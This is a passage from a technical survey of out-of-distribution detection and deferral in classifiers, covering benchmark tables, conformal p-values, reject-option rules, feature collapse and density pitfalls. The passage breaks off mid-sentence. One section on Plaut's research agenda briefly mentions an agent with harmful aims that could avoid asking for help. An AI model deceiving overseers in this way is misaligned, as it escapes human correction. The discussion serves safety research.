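| F-EDL | 91.20 ± 1.3% | 88.37 ± 0.3% | 75.35 ± 2.3% | 80.58 ± 0.2% |
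| DAPPr | 91.72 ± 1.2% | 89.39 ± 0.3% | 73.32 ± 3.3% | 79.11 ± 0.1% |
| Ensemble | 86.90 ± 0.0% | 89.92 ± 0.1% | 75.09 ± 0.2% | 80.02 ± 0.0% |

DAPPr clearly improved on the original EDL, but its advantage over F-EDL on CIFAR-10 was small, and for house numbers it was well within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, DAPPr did not beat F-EDL in either the first or the latest version of the paper. The gap for TinyImageNet is about 1.5 points, much larger than the variation between runs. Ni and colleagues took the EDL and F-EDL figures from an earlier paper, so differences in training could explain some of the gaps.

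The tests on networks trained on TinyImageNet include an ordinary softmax network as a baseline. On ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar objects, DAPPr's AUPR was 90.93%, against 90.39% for softmax. It was 79.51% against 78.51% on textures, and 57.52% against 51.65% on scenes. Only the improvement on scenes was large. None of the comparisons includes the energy score or nearest-neighbour distance, so they do not show whether DAPPr detects unfamiliar images better than these simpler scores.

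Much of DAPPr's detection performance comes from its regulariser. For a classifier of 200 bird species, DAPPr's average detection AUPR was 72.23% with the regulariser and 53.73% without it. I-EDL, another version of EDL, averaged about 63% on the same tests, so DAPPr beat it only with the regulariser. The possibilistic derivation alone therefore does not explain DAPPr's advantage on these tests. Adding the same regulariser to EDL gave an accuracy below 1%, which shows that the regulariser's benefit depends on the loss it is used with.

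The latest version also tests a language model, Mistral-7B, after fine-tuning it on the multiple-choice questions in OpenBookQA. The unfamiliar inputs were questions from ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA. The table shows the AUROC with standard deviations over five runs. IB-EDL is a version of EDL designed for language models.

| Method | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
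| Ordinary fine-tuning | 60.40 ± 1.3% | 53.30 ± 1.1% | 63.70 ± 1.1% |
| EDL | 77.34 ± 6.9% | 74.18 ± 6.3% | 78.28 ± 5.8% |
| IB-EDL | 88.58 ± 1.0% | 94.29 ± 0.4% | 83.85 ± 2.5% |
| DAPPr | 90.42 ± 1.2% | 95.12 ± 0.6% | 90.18 ± 2.3% |

DAPPr had the highest average on all three sets, but its lead was clear only on CommonsenseQA. These results show that it can recognise questions from a different source, but not that it can recognise questions the model would answer wrongly. A system that deferred on every unfamiliar question might withhold many correct answers.

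## From a typicality score to a decision to defer

A typicality score ranks inputs from familiar to unfamiliar, but it does not set the threshold for deferring. That threshold should depend on the usual scores of familiar inputs, how often unfamiliar inputs arrive, and how harmful a wrong answer or a deferral would be. Held-out familiar data can provide the usual scores, but the other quantities have to come from the setting where the system will be used.

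### Why a typicality of 0.2 is not a probability

How unusual a typicality of 0.2 is depends on the data. Suppose a class follows a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, η is the average squared distance of its members from the prototype, and m = 2. The share of the class that scores below 0.2 then falls from the earlier figure of 4.6% in one dimension to 1.8% in two and about 0.002% in ten. A threshold of 0.2 would flag one familiar input in 22 in one dimension, but only one in about 60,000 in ten dimensions.

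Typicality also differs from the probability that an input is familiar, which depends on how often unfamiliar inputs arrive. Suppose 50 familiar and five unfamiliar inputs with a typicality near 0.2 arrive each day. An input with that score then has a 91% probability of being familiar. If the number of such unfamiliar inputs rises to 50, the probability falls to 50%, although the typicality is the same.

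Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) explain in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that an outlier detector's raw scores come with no information about how familiar inputs score and no threshold that would limit false alarms. A set of familiar examples that the detector has not used before can provide both.

### Calibration with held-out familiar inputs

The procedure starts by splitting the familiar data. One part sets the prototypes and widths, and the other, the calibration set, stays out of that process. The system computes the largest typicality of each of the n calibration examples. For a new input, it then computes the conformal p-value:

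p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below the new one) / (n + 1).

Suppose there are 999 calibration examples, the new input has a typicality of 0.2, and four of the examples score 0.2 or less. The p-value is (1 + 4)/1,000 = 0.005. If 80 examples had scored that low, the p-value would be 0.081, and a typicality of 0.2 would be unremarkable.

A system that defers when p is at most 0.05 defers on any input that scores below the 50th-lowest of the 999 examples. The p-value depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same for every formula that ranks inputs the same way, and it works equally well for Mahalanobis distance or the energy score. Its smallest possible value is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.01 with 99 calibration examples.

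### What the guarantee covers

Bates and colleagues state that if the new input is familiar, the chance that p is at most t is no more than t, for any t between 0 and 1. This holds because a familiar input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, so without ties its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. With n = 999, 50 of the 1,000 places give a p-value of 0.05 or less.

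The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. A new camera or a different group of patients can break this condition. The guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the data distribution or the quality of the score.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that a user might have drawn. The false-alarm rate for one particular set can be higher or lower than t, and it follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)t rounded down. For t = 0.05, this gives:

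| Calibration examples | Range that contains the actual false-alarm rate for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|
| 99 | 1.7% to 10% |
| 999 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 9,999 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

Someone who has only one calibration set may want a guarantee for that set, not just on average over possible sets. Bates and colleagues therefore raise the p-values so that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, they are valid at every significance level for that set. With 1,000 calibration examples, their adjustment raises a p-value of about 0.025 to about 0.038. As a result, the system catches fewer unfamiliar inputs at the same threshold.

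The guarantee does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs the system misses. A detector that gave every input a random score would satisfy it, but at a threshold of 0.05 it would catch only 5% of the unfamiliar inputs.

The false-alarm rate in one class can also be much higher than an overall rate of 5%. If a rare diagnosis makes up 5% of familiar inputs and has the lowest typicalities, the system could defer on nearly every example of it and on hardly any other familiar inputs. Calibrating each class separately prevents this, but with only 19 calibration examples of a class, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05.

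The same idea can produce one p-value per class. *ConfHit* (2026) builds its method for generative design on a general form of the conformal p-value, defined for each candidate label. With typicality as the score, the system compares the input's typicality for class k with the typicalities of calibration examples for their own classes. It keeps every class with a p-value above the threshold. Suppose familiar inputs from two classes are normally distributed around 0 and 4, each with a variance of 1, and the threshold is 0.03. For an input at 2, the system keeps both classes, since each has a p-value of about 0.046. For an input at −2, it keeps only the class at 0, and for an input at −20, it keeps neither. These p-values don't have to sum to one, so they are non-normalised memberships on a scale with a known meaning for familiar inputs.

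### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive, 1% of them OOD, and the detector flags 5% of familiar inputs and 80% of OOD ones. It raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 familiar inputs and catches 80 of the 100 OOD ones. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14%, are correct. With the same detector, this share changes greatly with the proportion of OOD inputs:

| OOD share of inputs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
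|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |

Published tests often resemble the last row more than the second. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023), for instance, used equal numbers of familiar and OOD images in its main tests. A clinic that expects one unfamiliar image in a hundred cannot tell from such a test how reliable its alarms would be.

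In the 1% case, 20 of the 9,425 inputs that the system answers are OOD, so deferral lowers the OOD share among answered inputs from 1% to 0.2%. Whether that is worth 575 reviews depends on how much harm the errors would do.

A stricter threshold makes alarms more reliable. If lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.5% also lowers detection to 50%, there will be about 50 false alarms and 50 correct ones, but 50 OOD inputs will go undetected instead of 20.

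When inputs arrive in batches, a system can limit the proportion of flagged inputs that are false alarms. Bates and colleagues motivate this with fraud detection, where someone must review each suspicious transaction and may have to contact the customer. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most α × k/m, and flags the first k inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, the expected proportion of familiar inputs among those flagged is at most α, where the expectation again averages over calibration sets.

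The procedure needs a large calibration set when outliers are rare. With 999 calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. At α = 10%, the procedure must therefore flag either at least 100 inputs or none in a batch of 10,000 that contains only 100 OOD inputs. With 9,999 calibration examples, the smallest number it can flag, other than zero, falls to ten.

Some other ways of combining p-values fail because every p-value depends on the same calibration set. Fisher's method, which tests whether a batch contains any outliers, should raise a false alarm on 5% of clean batches at its usual setting. Bates and colleagues show that this rate approaches 20.5% as the batch and the calibration set grow, if the batch stays three times as large as the calibration set.

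### Ambiguity rejection and distance rejection

So far, the system defers only when an input looks unfamiliar, so it would still classify an ambiguous input that is highly typical of two classes. A full rule must defer when the largest typicality is low or when the two largest typicalities are close.

C. K. Chow studied the first part of this rule in 1957 and again in 1970. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the best strategy in Chow's model is to choose the most suitable class, but abstain when the expected loss exceeds the loss from rejection. If every error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.1, the system abstains when its largest class probability is below 0.9. Chow's model has no unlisted classes, so the probabilities can safely sum to one.

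In 1993, Dubuisson and Masson supplemented Chow's rule with a second test, for inputs that fit no class. It rejects an input when the mixture density, the denominator in Bayes' rule, is below a threshold. They called this distance rejection and used the term ambiguity rejection for Chow's kind. In the Gaussian example, their test rejects the input at −20, which Chow's rule accepts.

In *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012) apply both tests to non-normalised scores. Their score for each class is α/(α + d²), which is the typicality formula with m = 2 and η = α. They prefer distance-based scores here because they don't have to sum to one, which makes it easier to separate the two reasons for rejection.

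The largest score measures how well the input fits any class. The ratio of the second-largest score to the largest measures how closely the classes compete. With η = 4, suppose a system treats an input as unfamiliar if its largest typicality is at most 0.2, and otherwise as ambiguous if the ratio is above 0.5:

| Input | Largest typicality | Ratio of second to largest | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
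| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.38 | Answer |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | Defer as ambiguous |
| −2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Answer |
| −20 | 0.01 | 0.70 | Defer as unfamiliar |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 0.92 | Defer as unfamiliar |

The system should test for unfamiliarity before ambiguity. Far from both prototypes, the ratio approaches 1, so a system that checked for ambiguity first would call the inputs at −20 and 100 ambiguous. Telling the reviewer why the system deferred can also help. The system can send a short list of candidate classes with an ambiguous case, but such a list would be misleading for an unfamiliar one.

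Le Capitaine and Frélicot let the system select any number of classes, using a single threshold t. If the largest score is at most t, the system selects none. Otherwise, it selects classes in descending order of score and stops when the next score divided by the current one is at most t. With t = 0.5, the system selects two classes for scores of 0.85, 0.80, 0.20 and 0.10, and none for scores of 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

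Their experiments support using a ratio to detect ambiguity. On 15 of 16 data sets, the ratio rule gave a better trade-off between errors and the number of classes selected than an older rule based on the next score alone. Their own more elaborate measure, which compares whole blocks of scores, usually did better still. All the test inputs belonged to known classes, however, so the experiments do not test distance rejection.

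### Why the best rule adds two quantities

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, show that the best rule adds the two kinds of evidence, whereas the two-signal rule applies a separate threshold to each. They show this by comparing the expected loss from answering with that from deferring.

Let π be the share of inputs that are OOD. At a point x, let f be the density of familiar inputs and o the density of OOD inputs. Let r be the chance that the classifier's answer is wrong if the input is familiar, and let each such error cost 1. Deferring on a familiar input costs a, answering an OOD input costs b, and deferring on an OOD input costs c, which is less than b. Apart from a common factor, the expected costs at x are:

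- answering: (1 − π) × f × r + π × o × b
- deferring: (1 − π) × f × a + π × o × c

The system should defer when answering costs more. Dividing both sides by (1 − π) × f and rearranging gives the rule:

defer if r + (b − c) × π/(1 − π) × o/f > a.

The first term is the expected error on a familiar input. The second term grows with the density ratio o/f, with the share π of OOD inputs, and with the harm that deferral would prevent. If π is zero, the second term disappears and Chow's rule remains.

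For example, let a = 0.1, b = 5, c = 0.1 and π = 1%, so the density ratio has a weight of about 0.05. Familiar inputs come equally from normal distributions around 0 and 4 with a variance of 1, and OOD inputs are spread evenly from −50 to 50, so the input at 100 cannot occur:

| Input | Expected error r | Density ratio o/f | Weighted sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.08 | 0.022 | Answer |
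| 2 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.51 | Defer |
| −2 | Almost 0 | 0.37 | 0.018 | Answer |
| −3 | Almost 0 | 4.5 | 0.22 | Defer |
| −20 | Almost 0 | About 4 × 10⁸⁵ | Enormous | Defer |

Near the class at 0, the system answers inputs between about −2.7 and 1.4. If 10% of inputs were out-of-distribution (OOD), it would answer only those between about −1.6 and 1.2. The threshold for unfamiliarity therefore depends on the base rate of OOD inputs as well as on the calibration data.

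Adding the terms matters for inputs that are slightly doubtful in both ways. With an expected error of 0.08 and a density ratio of 1, the two terms are 0.08 and 0.05. Each is below 0.1, so the input would pass separate thresholds of 0.1, but their sum is 0.13 and the best decision is to defer.

Costs are often hard to state in common units, so Franc and colleagues also consider a version without them. The user sets a minimum share of familiar inputs that the system must accept and a maximum share of OOD inputs that it may accept, and the system minimises its error on the familiar inputs it accepts within those limits. The best score is again r plus a constant times o/f, but the system no longer needs π. In a test on artificial data with limits of 70% and 20%, a score based on the density ratio alone gave an error of 15.7%, and the best combination reduced it to 13.3%. Both had an AUROC of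 0.88, because AUROC does not reflect classification errors on familiar inputs. A score based on expected error alone could not meet the limits.

Narasimhan and colleagues derive the same kind of rule and use it to explain how normalised probabilities can mislead. Suppose there are two known classes and one unlisted class, whose true probabilities for an input are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90. A classifier trained only on the first two rescales their probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. Another input has true probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which rescaling leaves unchanged. Ranking inputs by their largest softmax probability therefore puts the first input above the second, although the first has a 0.90 probability of belonging to the unlisted class.

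*Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (2024) uses "density ratio" in a different sense. Its method compares the data with an idealised distribution on which the model would perform best, and in one case it also recovers Chow's rule.

### From typicality to the density ratio

Using typicality in place of the density ratio requires an assumption about how OOD inputs are distributed. In the example above, they are spread evenly, so o is constant and the ratio depends only on the familiar density. Away from the other class, the ratio is about 0.05 divided by the exponential typicality exp(−d²/2). If OOD inputs instead clustered near the known classes, an input could have both a high typicality and a high density ratio.

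The choice of typicality formula does not affect how inputs rank by typicality alone, but it does affect the result when typicality is added to expected error. Between −2 and −3, the true density ratio rises about twelvefold, while the reciprocal of the original typicality (with η = 1 and m = 2) only doubles. A system that adds typicality and expected error therefore needs to convert typicality to a suitable scale first.

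Expected error must also be on the right scale. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a test of 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. A model's largest answer probability helped predict which of its answers were correct, with or without fine-tuning for chat. But in the chat models it was a poor estimate of how often they were correct, so a rule that adds it to another term would need to recalibrate it first.

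Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove in *SCOD* that no algorithm trained only on familiar examples, however many it has, can come close to the best rule for every possible combination of familiar and OOD data. The only exception is a trivial case with no choice between ways of deferring. Low typicality is therefore a sensible signal for deferring only under an assumption about where unfamiliar inputs fall, and no amount of familiar calibration data can test that assumption.

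Recorded inputs from a deployed system can help, even without labels. The method in *SCOD* trains a second classifier to distinguish known familiar examples from the recorded inputs, then uses its output to estimate the density ratio. Franc and colleagues report that the method outperformed existing OOD detectors at the combined task. The second classifier can only learn about the kinds of unfamiliar input that were recorded.

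Narasimhan and colleagues also tested a simpler combination that needs no OOD examples. It adds the largest softmax probability to a transformed familiarity score. They measured the combined cost of errors and missed OOD images over all rates of deferral, so lower figures are better. These are some of the results for an ImageNet classifier:

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax alone | Combined with a residual score | Combined with a feature-length score |
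|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.241 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.234 | 0.170 | 0.257 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

The residual score measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data. Adding it helped on five of the eight test sets and hurt on the other three. Adding the feature-length score worsened results on all eight. Even the theoretically best rule therefore guarantees little if its familiarity score is poor.

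### The cost of review and the value of a safe default

In the base-rate example, the detector sends 575 inputs to review, 80 of which are OOD. Leaving aside whatever the reviewer changes on familiar inputs, deferral is worthwhile when a wrong answer on an OOD input is more than about 7.2 times as bad as having to do one review. This is easily true of a missed melanoma but probably not of a misfiled holiday photograph.

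A safe default can greatly reduce the loss from deferring. If slowing down or doing nothing incurs a tenth of the loss of a review, the break-even point falls to about 0.7. A default also covers the time before a person responds. Plaut recommends that a system act cautiously until help arrives, because a person may be too slow to check an action beforehand. But the default has to be safe in the situation, since stopping is sensible for a factory robot but may be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

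Deferral increases the number of correct answers only if the reviewer is right more often than the machine on the deferred inputs. At the rates that Combalia and colleagues found for untrained skin-lesion categories (6% for the algorithms and 26% for the dermatologists), reviewing the 80 OOD inputs would add 16 correct answers. If the reviewers were five percentage points less accurate than the machine on the 495 false alarms, reviewing those would lose about 25. Deferral would then reduce the total number of correct answers, but it could still be worthwhile if mistakes on unfamiliar lesions did more harm than mistakes on familiar ones.

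### Caution in unfamiliar situations

Plaut's research agenda applies the same approach to AI agents, which take actions instead of assigning labels. Plaut argues that many safety failures occur when an agent meets conditions that differ from its training. More varied training helps but cannot cover every situation. Plaut's example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and now finds a vase there. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral, so the robot should recognise this and ask for help or choose a safe fallback.

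One experiment tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor, a stronger trained system, for the rest of the level.

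An agent that asks for help should be compared with one that asks at random equally often, since any handover to a stronger player tends to raise the score. Asking when the largest action probability was low beat this baseline, as did a crude heuristic that asked with a fixed probability at every step and therefore asked more often on levels that took a long time. Several more sophisticated OOD detectors did not beat it, including support vector data description (SVDD), which fits a boundary around the training data, an approach similar to a typicality threshold. Plaut suggests that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than these detectors usually face. The crude heuristic worked only because running to the wall did no harm, and even the best methods had only moderate success.

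Another experiment gave 12 language models the option to quit 144 risky tasks involving simulated tools. A separate language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Instructions that specified when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Merely mentioning the option raised safety by 0.17. No prompt asked for safety without mentioning quitting, so the effect of the option cannot be separated from that of a general reminder about safety. The experiment also used no out-of-distribution detector.

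These results show that handing over or stopping can improve outcomes. But neither experiment had people review the deferred cases, so the results do not show how often a reviewer would miss a real problem after hundreds of false alarms, or whether a person and a deferring classifier would do better together than either would alone.

Plaut acknowledges that requests for help may become impractical when each supervisor has many agents, but argues that high-stakes systems should not operate without at least partial supervision. Another objection is that an agent with harmful aims could avoid asking. Plaut replies that the approach should be used during training, where it would make the agent uncertain about its objective and so give it a reason to ask. It is not meant to catch a deceptive agent afterwards.

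The agenda also includes two theorems about when caution can succeed. In the first, an agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Its average performance approaches the mentor's, and the rate at which it asks falls towards zero, even if some mistakes are irreparable. In the second, the agent has no mentor and can either act or choose a fallback that earns nothing. It explores outwards from familiar situations and always chooses the fallback in those too far away. This works only if the reward for acting changes gradually with distance, so that a small step into the unfamiliar cannot be disastrous. Both proofs assume that the agent can measure exactly how far a new situation is from familiar ones, which Plaut calls unrealistic for the mentor theorem.

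## Failures that come from the learned features

Typicality depends only on an input's feature vector. If the network discards whatever makes an input new, that vector may lie close to a known class's prototype, giving the input a high typicality. Changing η, m or the threshold does not help, because two inputs with identical feature vectors get identical scores under any formula. Lu and colleagues explain that prototype-based detectors rely on the assumption that the features of unfamiliar inputs differ markedly from the prototypes. Training a network to classify does not ensure this difference.

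### Directions that a classifier ignores

Suppose each input has two coordinates, and the familiar inputs form two classes with variance 1 in each direction, one around (0, 0) and the other around (4, 0). The second coordinate does not help to tell the classes apart, so a network can classify equally well with a feature vector that contains only the first. With η = 1 and m = 2, the largest typicalities are:

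| Input | Typicality from both coordinates | Typicality from the first coordinate only |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 3) | 0.1 | 1 |
| (0, 1000) | 0.000001 | 1 |
| (1, 1000) | 0.000001 | 0.5 |
| (−20, 0) | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

A detector that uses only the first coordinate still flags (−20, 0), which is unusual in the direction needed for classification, but it scores (0, 1000) as a perfect example of the first class.

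If the network shrank the second coordinate a thousandfold instead of dropping it, (0, 1000) would become (0, 1) and have a typicality of 0.5. Mahalanobis distance would undo the shrinking, because the familiar inputs' spread in that direction would also be a thousand times smaller. If the network drops the coordinate entirely, no distance measure can recover it.

Whether the detector should flag such an input depends on what the second coordinate means. Van Amersfoort and colleagues discuss the input (1, 1000) in a similar example. The value of 1,000 is presumably important if both coordinates are medical measurements, but the network is right to ignore it if the second is the surface temperature of a distant planet. The training labels are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to decide whether to flag the input.

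The same problem occurs with photographs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The feature vectors of dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The training task had not required features that distinguish cats from dogs.

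Logits are computed from the same feature vector, so they cannot recover information it lacks either. A smaller network that had learned only cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for confident confusion between a new class and a similar known one. To study it, the researchers arrange classes in a tree of categories and choose unknown classes between one and seven steps away from the known ones. The number of steps describes a test more precisely than "near" or "far", although classes that are close in the tree do not necessarily look alike.

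### Feature collapse and its remedies

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same place in feature space as familiar ones. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) examines this failure in networks that end in a Gaussian process, a model that is confident near its training data and uncertain far away. The Gaussian process is also confident about collapsed inputs, because their features coincide with those of training examples. The paper argues that the usual training objective for these networks directly encourages collapse. An output that falls with distance in feature space is therefore not enough to detect unfamiliar inputs, even when the network learns its features and that output together.

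One remedy is to limit how far the network may shrink distances between inputs. The gradient penalty in DUQ, whose outputs have the form of exponential typicality, is

λ × (‖∇ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)².

Here K_c is the output for class c, and the gradient ∇ measures how fast the sum of the outputs changes with the input. The penalty is zero when the gradient has length 1, and it grows when the sum changes too quickly or too slowly.

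A one-sided penalty, which penalises only strong reactions, allows collapse because a network with constant outputs incurs no penalty. Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared the one-sided and two-sided penalties on two crescent-shaped classes. With the two-sided penalty, DUQ was confident only near the training data. It did clearly worse with the one-sided penalty or with no penalty.

The DUQ paper acknowledges that even the two-sided penalty does not mathematically rule out collapse. The penalty constrains one gradient, so it has no effect on directions at right angles to that gradient. In the example with two coordinates, a gradient of (1, 0) has length 1 and incurs no penalty, although the network ignores the second coordinate. The paper describes its explanation of why the penalty works as speculative. The experiments still support using it, since DUQ detected house numbers much better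 with it than without it.

Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch distances, but on its own it does not prevent shrinking. Residual networks can prevent both, because each block adds its input x to a learned change g(x). If g changes the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most c, with c below 1, then the whole block satisfies

(1 − c) × ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (y + g(y))‖ ≤ (1 + c) × ‖x − y‖.

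A function is bi-Lipschitz if the distance between any two outputs is bounded above and below by positive constant multiples of the distance between their inputs. DDU detects unfamiliar inputs by the density of their features. It combines spectral normalisation with residual connections to make those features what *probly* calls "approximately bi-Lipschitz". The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) uses the same restriction but replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process.

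The lower limit weakens quickly as blocks are added. With c = 0.5, ten blocks can shrink a distance by a factor of 1,024. The inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1000) could then be only 0.98 apart, which gives a typicality of 0.51 if η is still 1. With c = 0.9, ten blocks could shrink distances by a factor of ten billion. These are worst cases, and a trained network may preserve distances much better, but the restriction does not guarantee this.

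The limits also cannot hold everywhere in a typical image classifier. A CIFAR image contains 3,072 numbers, while a feature vector may contain 512, and any continuous function that reduces the number of dimensions maps some different inputs to the same point. The limits also concern distances between pixel values. Two photographs of the same dog can be much farther apart in pixel values than a photograph of that dog and one of a similar unknown animal, so features that preserve pixel distances could place the unknown animal closer to the dog than a second photograph of the same dog.

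The researchers who replaced DUQ's gradient penalty with spectral normalisation in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* also compared the resulting network with DDU. These are their detection scores for a CIFAR-100 classifier, where higher is better:

| Method | House numbers (SVHN) | Scenes (LSUN) |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of networks | 82.9 ± 0.9 | 86.5 ± 0.8 |
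| DUQ on an existing feature extractor | 83.6 ± 4.0 | 87.2 ± 2.1 |
| DUQ, whole network trained | 88.7 ± 6.3 | 90.8 ± 6.7 |
| DDU | 89.6 ± 1.6 | 92.1 ± 0.6 |

Training the whole network improved DUQ's average score, which suggests that features suited to measuring distance matter more than the output formula alone. But DUQ's results varied much more than DDU's. The comparison has no version of DDU without spectral normalisation, so it does not show how much that restriction contributes to DDU's performance.

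Requiring a network to respond to every change in its input can also make classification harder. If we know that some changes are irrelevant, we can instead design the network to ignore them. Convolutional networks, for example, respond in much the same way to an object wherever it appears in the image. Van Amersfoort and colleagues recommend this approach, but it requires knowing in advance which changes never indicate an unfamiliar input.

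### Missing familiar features

Many unknown classes are still easy to detect, even though the network never learned features for them. According to the familiarity hypothesis, proposed in 2022, scores such as the largest logit work mainly because familiar features are missing, and hardly at all because new ones are present. For example, an animal classifier may have features that respond to fur, ears and paws. A photograph of a kettle activates few of them, so every logit stays low, even though no feature responds to the spout.

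The paper that proposed the hypothesis describes a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested on all ten. On average, images from known classes activated about ten features above a fixed level, while images from unknown classes activated about six. The feature vectors of unknown classes also tended to lie near the centre of the feature space, while training had moved the known classes outwards.

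A second experiment tested which features caused the low scores. The researchers trained a network on eight classes of objects, including dogs and boats, then blurred the objects in photographs to see which features responded to them. They also measured how much each feature lowered the logits of images from seven unknown classes, compared with its usual contribution in known classes. In the lowest-scoring image, the logit was about 7.5 lower than usual, and features that normally respond to the object and support its class caused 6.2 of that drop. Across all 857 unfamiliar images, these features explained nearly all of the variation in the scores.

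This is good evidence for the hypothesis in that network. But the blurring left the objects' outlines visible, so the experiment may have missed features that respond to outlines.

The hypothesis predicts that hiding part of a known object will make it look unfamiliar. When the researchers blurred the known objects, the AUROC for separating them from unknown ones fell from 67.1% to 54.0%. The hypothesis also predicts that a detector will miss an unknown object beside a known one, because the known object activates all the usual features. An attacker could also hide an unknown object by adding familiar features to the background.

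To see how this affects typicality, suppose one feature responds to dogs and another to boats, with class prototypes at (10, 0) and (0, 10). The logits equal the two features, and η = 25 and m = 2:

| Image | Feature vector | Largest logit | Largest typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear dog | (10, 0) | 10 | 1 |
| A partly hidden dog | (5, 0) | 5 | 0.5 |
| An unknown object slightly like both | (3, 3) | 3 | 0.30 |
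| A dog beside an unknown object that activates neither feature | (10, 0) | 10 | 1 |
| A dog in a boat | (10, 10) | 10 | 0.2 |

Typicality shares the largest logit's main weakness, since both miss the unknown object beside the dog. Unlike the largest logit, typicality also responds to unusual combinations of known features, and here it ranks a dog in a boat as less familiar than an unknown object. This could help detect some strange scenes but would also cause false alarms on ordinary ones.

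If an image contains several objects, a system could locate each one and score it separately. This would help it detect an unknown object beside a known one, provided the object detector can find kinds of objects it was not trained on.

The proposers also predicted that the largest logit would beat Mahalanobis distance, which weights features in the same way for every class and therefore includes many that are irrelevant to the class in question. The AUROCs for detecting unknown classes agreed:

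| Data | Largest logit | Largest softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 87.8% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.7% | 72.6% | 54.0% |
| ImageNet, easier unknown classes | 81.8% | 78.5% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet, harder unknown classes | 73.2% | 71.8% | 51.5% |

In the CIFAR tests, the known and unknown classes came from the same collection of images, so the tests measured near-OOD detection. Mahalanobis distance had done much better at detecting house numbers, which differ from CIFAR-10 in style as well as subject. The poor CIFAR results are evidence against using a simple form of typicality to recognise new classes of similar images, but they do not show that irrelevant features were the only cause of the failure.

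### The choice of representation

In the failures described so far, the features lack information that a detector needs. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that density can mislead even when the features keep all the information and the density estimate is exact. They start from the principle that an invertible change of representation, such as switching from Cartesian to polar coordinates, should not change which inputs are outliers, but it can change which inputs density scores mark as outliers.

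In one dimension, changing the representation divides the density at each point by the slope of the transformation, so stretching a region lowers its density and compressing it raises it. In the mixture with centres at 0 and 4, the density is about 0.12 at the point 1 and about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁸ at −20. A transformation that stretches the line about twelvefold around 1 and compresses it enormously around −20 could change these densities to 0.01 and 0.1, making the outlier appear ten times as probable as the ordinary point.

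Le Lan and Dinh prove that such a function exists for almost any desired ranking, provided the scores vary continuously and stay above some positive number. They also show how, in two or more dimensions, to swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. Training features to follow a standard Gaussian therefore does not guarantee that outliers will have low density, even if the features match the Gaussian perfectly.

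A small example with coloured pixels shows why this matters. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, spread over a wide range of values. About one in 1,000 is white, and the white pixels lie in a range with a thousandth of the volume, so black and white have the same density. A person would pick the white pixels as outliers, but a density threshold picks only a few dark grey ones that look almost black.

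Le Lan and Dinh's formal results concern density, but distances depend on the representation as well. Suppose a system replaces each input in the one-dimensional example with the share of familiar inputs that lie below it. The new values run from 0 to 1, the density is 1 everywhere, and the prototypes are at about 0.25 and 0.75. If η is again the average squared distance of a class's members from their prototype, it falls from 1 to about 0.021. With m = 2, the largest typicalities change as follows:

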